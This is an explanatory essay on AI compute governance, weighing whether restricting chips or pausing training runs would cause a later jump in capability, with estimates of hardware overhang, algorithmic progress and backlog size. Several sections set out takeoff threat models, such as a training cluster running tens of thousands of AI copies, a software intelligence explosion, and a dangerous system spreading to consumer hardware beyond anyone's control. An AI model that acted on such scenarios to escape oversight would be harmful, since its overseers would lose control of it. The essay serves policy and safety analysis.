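# Would restricting computing power make AI progress lumpier? The hardware overhang argument and the record of governments

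## Computing power, overhang and lumpy progress

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on large stocks of specialised computer chips. The chips are physical and costly, very few firms make them, and in recent years governments have begun to restrict who may own or use them. One objection to such restrictions is that progress might stall and then come all at once, if chips pile up while a law holds AI systems back, or if plenty of good hardware already exists and only the software is missing. Judging that objection requires knowing what the chips do, what makes AI systems more capable, and what people mean by "overhang" and "lumpy" progress.

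### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The first were graphics processing units (GPUs), designed to draw images on a screen. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began using them for neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation.

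A neural network consists of a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them. Training sets the weights: the network predicts, for example, the next word of a text, the computer measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly, and this repeats over an enormous body of text. The whole process is called a training run. Inference means using the finished model to turn a question into an answer, without changing the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the factors that determine how much compute a training run uses, chiefly the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of times the network goes through the data.

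Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the largest known training run when Epoch compiled the figure. A good AI chip of 2023 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 16,000 years to do the training, and 100,000 chips would need about two months. In practice they would take longer, because chips do not always run at peak speed. The largest systems hold more than 100,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

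Running the finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The computer passes the text through the weights once for each word or piece of a word it writes, without going through the training data again. One copy mainly needs enough chip memory to hold the weights and enough speed to answer users promptly, which Sastry and colleagues estimate takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips". At 50 chips a copy, a developer that has just finished a training run on 100,000 chips could start 2,000 copies on the same machines. Running models, known as inference, still takes up most AI compute in total because so many people use them at once. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though both estimates are several years old.

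### More chips, better chips, better algorithms

More compute improves models in a fairly regular way. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws", curves that show a model's prediction error falling smoothly as its size, data and training compute increase. Developers have acted on these laws by training with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Developers bought more and better chips and ran training for longer. Algorithms also improved, so each operation achieved more.

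Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, current to November 2026, has the most recent figures on chip supply. The combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find that slowdown statistically significant. Epoch AI estimated earlier that the installed stock, as distinct from new sales, had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). For Nvidia's chips alone, it estimates growth of about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

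All of these figures combine the number of chips with their quality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts in units of Nvidia's H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 chips. The chips themselves improve more slowly than these totals grow. Performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023 in Epoch AI's data, compared with an older estimate by Sastry and colleagues of a doubling every two to two and a half years, or 32 to 41 per cent a year. Dividing total growth of 2.5 times a year by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so buyers spend very roughly 70 per cent more on AI chips each year and get half as much again for every dollar. The estimate is rough because the two series start in different years. Performance per dollar has also risen unevenly. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then about doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to make up most new spending.

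Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Measurements of it also include the effect of better training data, which may account for much of the gain. The rate is so uncertain that the data support little more than "several times a year". Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), collected the published estimates and found error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A widely used older estimate, from data up to 2023, is threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute so far.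 Such lines rest on a handful of models, and Ho notes that the approach has sometimes produced absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year.

*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If physical compute stays fixed for two years, effective compute still grows ninefold at the threefold yearly rate, or a hundredfold at Ho's tenfold rate.

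That multiplication assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, but they may. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from small models to measure what each contributed, added other innovations from the literature, and could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat its predecessor by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that amount. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for real models is extrapolated to 100,000 times as much computation, so it is suggestive at best. If the result holds, limiting the size of training runs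 would also slow some algorithmic progress.

### Measuring lumpiness

Progress is lumpy when a large share of it arrives in a few big steps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, describes a way to measure the size of a step in years. For a measurable quantity, the group calculates how many years of progress at the previous rate a new data point represents, then subtracts the years that have passed since the last data point. It counts steps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred years or more as large.

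Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best AI system's score on some test rises from 100 points in year 0 to 150 in year 5, a gain of 10 points a year. In year 6, a new system scores 300. The extra 150 points equal 15 years of progress at the old rate, but only one year has passed, so the jump is 14 years. Now suppose instead that a law forbids improvement from year 5 until it lapses in year 10, and that the next record, in year 11, is 210. The gain of 60 points equals six years of progress at the old rate, and six years have passed since year 5, so the jump is zero.

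The zero follows from AI Impacts' definition, under which a century of standstill followed by a century's expected progress in one go is not a discontinuity. The method counts only progress beyond the old trend, so it misses a rapid return to that trend. Yet in the example all 60 points came within a year of the law's end, at six times the old speed, and people who had to adapt to the new systems would notice. Catch-up growth, meaning unusually fast progress back towards the earlier trend after an interruption, therefore needs its own measure. The obvious one is the speed after the restart divided by the speed before the stop. Ten years is also a coarse threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. At fivefold growth a year, a jump of just two years would equal a 25-fold increase in training compute.

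AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) examines how common jumps were in 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. On average, 14 per cent of a trend's total progress came from jumps of a century or more that clearly broke with the past. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average for all technology. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. In AI, chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning, although there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

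How lumpy progress looks depends heavily on how it is measured. Sastry and colleagues point out that prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases, while ability at a particular task can appear suddenly. Critics attribute part of that suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

### Two meanings of overhang

Hardware overhang is existing compute that nobody yet uses for the most capable systems. Capability could rise quickly once software or law allows that use. The term covers two situations that are easy to confuse.

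Sometimes the hardware for a more capable system exists before the software does. If a researcher then finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute, existing data centres can immediately train a system that would otherwise have taken ten times as many chips, and then run thousands of copies of it. The stock of chips they could draw on is large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced AI. Those chips are mostly in use, however, and their owners would have to take them away from paying work. The same chips can also do more as inference improves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold.

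In other cases, all the inputs are available, but a rule keeps developers from using them fully. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang in this sense, as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, mainly through larger training runs. Overhang can then be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, the most the richest developer can afford when the law takes effect. If the largest affordable run keeps growing fivefold a year, after two years it will be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 25 times the cap, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude above it.

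A small model by the economist Li Gan illustrates the same point from the developer's side. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a developer that waits a year has four times as much. If its original development path would have required half its compute, it can now follow that path a year late with one eighth. In Gan's model the developer uses the difference for safety research, but a developer in a hurry could use it to catch up.

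A large overhang does not guarantee a jump either. The rule must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it, and they must then be able to catch up to where they would have been without it, rather than resume at the old pace from where they stopped. The dispute over pauses in AI development centres on whether they could catch up.

### Why governments restrict chips

A government that wants to slow or steer AI could try to restrict data, algorithms, skilled people or chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are by far the easiest to govern, because they can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few suppliers make them.

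A big AI data centre is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. Some operators might still put a data centre underground or inside another factory, and seeing a building does not reveal what its chips are computing. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips can be counted, and their specification sheets list their speed, but there is no such figure for a research team's talent.

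The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI, which also counts the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, estimates Nvidia's share of total computing power at over 60 per cent.

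All this works best for large concentrations of chips. The few dozen chips that run a single copy of a model are very hard to find, which is one reason legal thresholds are based on the compute used in training runs. Counting chips does not track algorithms or people at all. A limit on compute will therefore usually allow algorithmic progress to continue, and often chip manufacture too. Held-back capability accumulates under these conditions.

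Four questions follow for any limit on computing power, whether a Cold War export list or a proposed ceiling on training runs:

1. What was limited? A ban on selling chips abroad, a ceiling on a single training run and a freeze on a country's whole stock leave very different things untouched.

2. What kept growing meanwhile? The candidates are the number of chips, their quality, the algorithms, and the money and skill that developers could bring to bear on the day the limit went.

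3. How did the limit end? It may have expired on a fixed date, or fallen to a repeal or a court ruling. Officials may have loosened it year by year, or people may have evaded it until it meant little.

4. What did progress do afterwards? It may have resumed at its old rate, run faster until it regained the earlier trend, or gone past that trend altogether.

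## Whether spare hardware would let new software jump ahead

The oldest version of the overhang argument doesn't involve governments. Computers might keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone can write the software for a machine as capable as a person. Whoever wrote it could then run it on hardware far better than it needs, and the world would go from having no such machines to having a great many in a short time.

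### A late discovery on cheap computers

In October 2010 Carl Shulman, then at the institute now called MIRI, and Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, presented this argument at a philosophy conference in Munich. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), questions a forecast then common among AI enthusiasts that cheap processors would exceed the human brain within a few decades, that the software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. In his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg found the hardware forecast fairly plausible but doubted that the software would follow as predicted. He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected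 that the missing ideas were rare and that adding researchers did not produce them much faster.

What happens next depends on whether hardware or software is scarce. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level system needs about the largest machine its developers can afford, which leaves little for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is scarce, hardware passes the level needed for one copy and keeps improving, so as soon as the software works, its owners can run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after a single copy became affordable, the same budget pays for 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, copies. Sandberg concluded that the transition would be fairly gradual if human-level AI arrived early and very sharp if it arrived late.

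The idea spread quickly among people worried about AI. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who expected the first AI to find itself on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the surplus a "computing overhang" and went further, arguing that AIs copied across the world's hardware could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. The definition in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) requires only that enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software appears, so that the first such system is probably one of many.

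Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider audience, but some of its early readers were unconvinced. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion, one participant asked why a project would reach human level without already using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software. Another thought the spare hardware had probably been used up already, and that using it was a one-off event. A third suggested that the right algorithm might have so little in common with adding hardware to machine learning that it fails completely until it suddenly works, but conceded that spare hardware would not explain such a jump in software.

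Events since then have mostly supported the sceptics. Developers found methods that turn more computation into more capability, and they trained on ever more chips without waiting for a complete theory of intelligence. So the twenty years of unused hardware improvement that Sandberg's late scenario requires have not built up. A method that needs far less computation could still appear, but it would have to beat systems that already use a great deal of hardware.

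One part of the 2010 argument is also in tension with the rest. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten, because some research steps must follow others. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher would face the same difficulty. Running each copy faster would help, but today's language models write one word at a time, each depending on the last, so a thousand times the chips would not make a single copy a thousand times faster. The amount of spare hardware is therefore a poor guide to how far research would jump ahead.

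If one accepts the argument, it favours restricting chip manufacture. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but asked who would want to do that. Bostrom took up the same question in a later chapter. According to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, more hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, lets people build it with less understanding, and makes for a larger overhang and a faster explosion. Holding back chip manufacture would therefore shrink this kind of overhang, whereas forbidding large training runs while factories kept running would enlarge the other kind, which is the starting point of the argument about pauses.

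### Copies from a finished training run

Neural networks need far more computing power to train than to run, so even if chips are scarce throughout, a developer that finishes a training run has a cluster large enough to run many copies of the model. Sandberg had assumed instead, in 2010, that a project with barely enough hardware for its first human-level system would have little left to run more of them.

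Counting 2,000 copies on a cluster of 100,000 chips understates how much work the cluster can do, because each copy can serve many users at once. A rough calculation goes like this:

1. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the 100,000 chips perform 10²⁰.

2. Writing one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, takes roughly two operations for every weight the model uses. Assume a model that uses a trillion weights per token, which makes 2 × 10¹² operations.

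3. Chips run well below their peak when they generate text. At an assumed tenth of peak speed, the cluster writes 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹²), or 5 million tokens a second.

4. If each stream of text runs at 50 tokens a second, the cluster supports 100,000 streams at once, or 50 for each copy of the weights.

Fifty tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, or about fifteen times the speed of ordinary speech, so the cluster would produce text as fast as 1.5 million people talking nonstop. The model size and efficiency are assumptions. A model that used ten times as many weights per token would cut the number of streams to 10,000, and long documents would cut it further because they fill the chips' memory. Still, within days of finishing a new model, one company could go from no copies to at least the low tens of thousands working at once, without buying more chips.

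This is far short of what Muehlhauser and Bostrom described. Even Colossus 2, about fifteen times as powerful as that cluster, would run about 1.5 million streams on the same assumptions, which is the population of a large city and far below that of the world. A stream of text is also not the same as a colleague. If a model makes mistakes that a person has to catch, 100,000 copies will make more than anyone can check, and copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

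Running the copies also takes chips away from training the next model and serving paying customers. Once a training run finishes, the developer can redirect a lot of computing power to copies very quickly, but it will use all of it this way only if the new model's work is worth more than anything else the chips could do. A model that could do AI research well would probably meet that condition.

### Altman's case for starting early

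Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the older argument as a reason to build AGI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he considered how soon AGI (in OpenAI's usage, AI systems generally smarter than humans) would arrive and how fast much more powerful successors would follow, a period known as takeoff. He wrote that the safest combination was an early arrival with a slow takeoff. An early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and coordination also seemed easier to him if AGI came early. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

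In the same post, Altman also wrote that it might become important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. He expected that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. Both passages are excerpted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. So he did not think that every limit on compute makes takeoff worse.

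Readers on that forum disagreed about what Altman meant by the overhang. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would have spent far less on chips than they could, leaving the most room for a quick expansion. Another took Altman to mean that after ten more years of hardware progress, the same system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be right, because waiting makes each chip better, while an early arrival leaves more unused money and factory capacity to draw on. Which effect gives the larger jump depends on how close developers are to the limit of what they can buy, and in early 2023 they were not close.

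Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reply to the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that using all the hardware would keep progress gradual, because they think intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzee to human was continuous, but it was quick by the standards of evolution and far too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computers might be just clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that make a thousand better AIs possible. To show how much room there is for improvement, they compare the electricity used by data centres and human bodies. A human body uses about 100 watts, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws as much as 250,000 people. The comparison shows that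 physics permits far more efficient thinking, but it is little evidence of how soon humans or machines will work out how to achieve it.

They also argue that if building an AI takes much more computation than running it, the training cluster can run large numbers of fast copies once training ends, however early that happens. This seems the hardest of their objections for Altman to answer, because it does not depend on any view about thresholds. Starting early with fewer chips would reduce the number of copies, but there would still be thousands.

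Their third objection concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Soares's earlier argument that some steps in this work have to wait for others, so ten times the staff could not do a decade of it in a year. On that view, every year by which AGI comes sooner is a year of alignment work lost, whatever the effect on the overhang. Altman implicitly replies in his post when he says that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. If he is right, the years before such models exist are less useful for alignment than they seem. Much of the disagreement about haste is about how useful those years are and has little to do with hardware.

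Altman later sought enormous sums for new chip production and data centres. Lovely pointed out the conflict with his overhang argument at the time, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the argument was an excuse. Altman's inconsistency does not refute the argument, and someone might reasonably want more chips once everyone else is buying them. But the building also bears on the argument's merits, because Altman's case for hurrying was that compute was still scarce, and a company that works to end that scarcity removes its own reason to hurry.

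### The reserve before 2022 and the shortage now

A large overhang probably existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although much of it was not yet in the form of AI chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the resources that were already available. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could adapt the designs to language models. Chip factories could switch from other products to GPUs. Huge amounts of text already existed in digital form, and most office work already took place on computers, where AI could access it.

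The essay puts the resulting growth in the world's AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 at 1,000-fold, which looks too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year would give roughly 160-fold growth by the spring of 2026, or about 400-fold at the top of its interval. Capacity has clearly grown, though, and even 160-fold growth is extraordinary for a physical product.

It did take four years, because spare factory capacity cannot turn into computing power overnight. Companies have to design the chips, order them, wait for them, and put up buildings with enough electricity to run them. Developers could use the spare capacity only as fast as money and construction allowed, so people outside the industry saw a series of better models rather than a single leap. The release of ChatGPT also did much to bring in the money. Hurrying therefore set off the expansion, although Altman's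 argument might have led one to hope it would keep compute scarce. Developers then used the new chips more or less as they arrived.

It is harder to say how much of that reserve is left. According to the essay, some of these advantages should eventually run out, and the slower growth in Epoch AI's sales figures since 2023 is consistent with that. Because the industry has already turned over much of its most advanced capacity to AI, further growth has to come from new factories and better chips, or from outbidding the remaining customers.

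Some developers are visibly short of computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had frequent service outages, and at least three times its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its programming tool Claude Code worse, once for more than a month. Idle capacity does still turn up, but a competitor takes it. xAI, for example, could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and is handing it to Anthropic.

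A jump is still possible during a shortage, because chips that are all in use may not be doing the most valuable work they could. Most AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced systems, and if a new model could do far more valuable work per chip, owners would move their chips to it within weeks by changing what they run. A shortage makes that switch more expensive, and it makes a surprise expansion by an obscure group with little money unlikely. It does much less to prevent a jump by a company that already controls a million chips and decides to use them differently.

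### Better software on the same chips

Software could also advance quickly even if nobody built another chip. If AI systems become able to do all the work of AI researchers, they could find better algorithms. Those would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which could find further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that this loop could plausibly make progress accelerate with hardware held constant.

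Whether it does so depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. But if the number of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers rises with efficiency, by a factor of 2^*r* per doubling of research. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^*r* times as long as the one before.

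If *r* is 2, the workforce quadruples while the work doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is one half, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold while the work doubles, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last and progress slows down. The dispute about acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is entirely about whether *r* is above or below 1, and how long it stays there.

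Eth and Davidson concentrate on estimating these returns to research. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also models how much progress initially speeds up when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limit. The distance to that limit determines the size of the jump. If software can improve only tenfold, the acceleration will be brief, but if it can improve a millionfold, the acceleration could change a great deal before it stops. Both studies rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Published rates of algorithmic progress also differ so widely that nobody should be confident whether the returns are above or below 1.

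The loop as described also omits experiments. Finding better algorithms requires training models to see what works, and that takes chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half waiting for test runs, making the first half instantaneous with AI would only double its speed. Sandberg had listed the same obstacle in 2010, observing that researchers must design experiments, carry them out and wait for the results before they can move on. A fixed stock of chips makes the problem worse, because chips running AI systems that do research can't run experiments at the same time.

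But better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and a large staff of tireless researchers could plan tests more carefully and abandon failures earlier. How much this helps depends on whether tests on small models predict what works on large ones. If they do, a fixed cluster can test thousands of ideas and the loop may keep going. But in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain they traced seems to appear only in large runs, and a fixed cluster can do only a few of those at a time.

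*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judges that AI tools did little to speed up research overall until recently, but seem to be starting to in 2026. Part of its evidence is that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to their own company's tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. This shows that the tools are useful, but not how much they speed up research. The evidence also comes from a period when the supply of chips was growing fast, so it doesn't show what the same engineers, or their AI systems, would achieve with no new chips. If large experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, a ban on buying more chips would slow software progress less than a ceiling on the size of training runs, because developers could still run large experiments on the chips they have.

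## The argument that a pause would be followed by a jump

Critics of a pause in AI development argue that if a government capped training runs while chip factories kept working, the end of the cap would bring a burst of progress, more dangerous than the steady growth it replaced. For the burst to happen, four things have to be true:

1. A rule stops developers from training more capable systems.
2. Chips, algorithms and the money available for training keep growing in the meantime.
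3. The rule ends suddenly, whether by repeal, expiry or evasion.
4. Developers can then put the backlog to use very quickly.

If any of these four fails, the jump shrinks or disappears. Even if they all hold, the pause was a mistake only if the late jump did more harm than the delay did good.

### How Belrose and Bostrom think a pause could backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the case in 2023, during a week of debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argues that people get complicated things right by trial and error. If each AI system is only a little more capable than the last, alignment researchers can find its faults in time and use systems they have already tested to help with the next one. A sudden rise in capability leaves no time for this, and Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such rises. She also thinks that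 progress is gradual by default, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In her view, a pause would therefore create a danger that is otherwise unlikely.

Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave hardware alone, since chips have so many other uses that a ban on improving them would be much harder to pass. If performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A government could lift the limit in stages, but she doubted that one would manage it. She thought pressure to end the pause would grow as countries outside it caught up, and that the end date would then depend on political fighting and have little connection to the state of safety research.

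The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so a 16-fold increase after a ten-year pause equals about 1.7 years of progress at that rate. By AI Impacts' measure, that is not a discontinuity. Cheaper chips alone are therefore not enough to support the argument, which also requires better algorithms or bigger budgets to accumulate during the pause.

Belrose also worried that a pause would confine alignment researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. That concern is weaker now, because a pause starting in late 2026 would leave them with far more capable systems to study. Her evidence was that alignment research achieved little before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. This is a good reason to give researchers capable models, but it does less to justify building a new one every few months.

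The overhang plays a much smaller part in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asks when AI far beyond human ability should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40. Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to test.

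Bostrom raises the overhang near the end of his paper, as one of fourteen ways a pause could backfire. He writes that if hardware and algorithms improve throughout the pause, lifting it could lead to "explosive advances" before people have had a chance to get used to weaker systems. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until a dangerous system can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can control it. He does not estimate how likely either outcome is. In his models of timing, the danger falls as people wait, and there is no penalty for accumulating chips. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

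### The size of the backlog

If several inputs keep growing during a pause of *T* years, the backlog is the product of their yearly growth factors, raised to the power *T*:

backlog = (*g*₁ × *g*₂ × *g*₃ …)^*T*

At recent rates, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so a three-year pause would create a 3.4-fold backlog. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the backlog would be (1.5 × 3)³, or 91-fold. If developers could also spend 1.7 times as much each year, roughly the recent growth in purchases of AI chips, it would reach about 450-fold. After a six-month pause, the three factors combined would create a backlog of only 2.8-fold. The short, late pause that Bostrom favours would therefore leave little to catch up on, unless AI systems were by then doing much of the research and algorithms were improving far faster than now.

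The size of the backlog depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. With Anson Ho's range for algorithms of twofold to fiftyfold a year, three years of progress in hardware and algorithms together give a backlog of between 27-fold and about 420,000-fold.

The size of the backlog also depends on what the rule forbids. Better algorithms add to it only if developers may not use them. Under a ceiling on the FLOP of a training run, a developer that finds a better method can legally train a better model the next day, so algorithmic progress reaches the public as it happens. Only chips and money accumulate, and three years of growth in both makes a backlog of (1.5 × 1.7)³, or about 17. A ban on any system more capable than today's would hold back all three inputs and leave the full backlog of 450. Even under a FLOP ceiling, though, developers could not benefit from methods that help only in very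 large runs until the ceiling was lifted, and many of the important methods may be of this kind.

A reader's comment under *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and later published on LessWrong, estimates a much larger jump, by a factor of 32,768, after a three-year pause. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good at inference as the 3090, so the commenter expected three more generations to bring a factor of 4³, or 64. The commenter also expected algorithms to improve at least as much, for another 64, and developers' willingness to spend to double each year, for a factor of 8.

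| Growth over three years | The LessWrong comment | Recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 3.4 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 at threefold a year; 1,000 at tenfold |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 4.9 |
| Product | about 32,800 | about 450; about 16,600 |

The hardware factor is far too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take closer to seven years than three. The algorithm factor amounts to fourfold a year, well below Ho's best guess of tenfold. Doubling the budget each year is only a little faster than recent growth in chip purchases, but it assumes that companies keep setting aside more money for giant training runs while such runs are illegal. The total is not absurd, since using Ho's rate gets within a factor of two of it. But reaching it that way relies on a thousandfold gain in algorithms, most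 of which a cap on FLOP would not hold back.

### Whether the inputs would keep growing

This arithmetic assumes that the pause would not change the growth rates. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* disputes that. It argues that if developers could not do larger runs, demand would fall for everything that goes into them. Companies would invest less in designing chips and building factories, investors would put less money into research, and fewer people would enter the field. Each of these would be a bottleneck after the pause. The essay cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence, arguing that manufacturers who expanded cautiously during a boom would be even more cautious if their best customers had to stop growing.

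Several commenters were unconvinced. Nvidia became a large company by selling cards for video games, and people would keep using existing AI models. Chip companies plan years ahead and have commitments to meet, so any cut in their research would come late. One commenter thought a pause would deter talent only if it lasted five years or more and everyone expected it to continue. The shortage might also have had other causes, such as physical limits on how fast anyone can build a factory, or Nvidia's near-monopoly, which gave it little reason to make more chips. In either case, the shortage would be little evidence of what happens when demand falls.

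The most damaging reply came from a commenter who accepted that the essay's reasoning might hold for a thorough pause on all AI research, but thought the only pause anyone could hope governments would agree to was a cap on the largest training runs. The commenter estimated that such a cap would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem in place, because inference and small-scale research would go on much as before. The cap might even draw in new companies, which could use the time to learn what the leaders already know and be ready to compete with them when it ended.

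The 90 per cent figure is a guess, but the direction seems right. Inference already uses most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so most of the buyers are companies that a cap on the largest runs would not directly affect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

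The essay's author still has a point about growth, because part of what companies pay for is the prospect of better models. If the law ruled those out, sales might hold steady rather than rise. The world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, so the past year's sales make up about 70 per cent of it. If sales stayed at that level for three years, the stock would roughly triple (1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1). If they kept growing at the old rate, it would multiply by 36. Even a pause that immediately stopped sales from growing would therefore leave some backlog, but about a twelfth of what the formula predicts.

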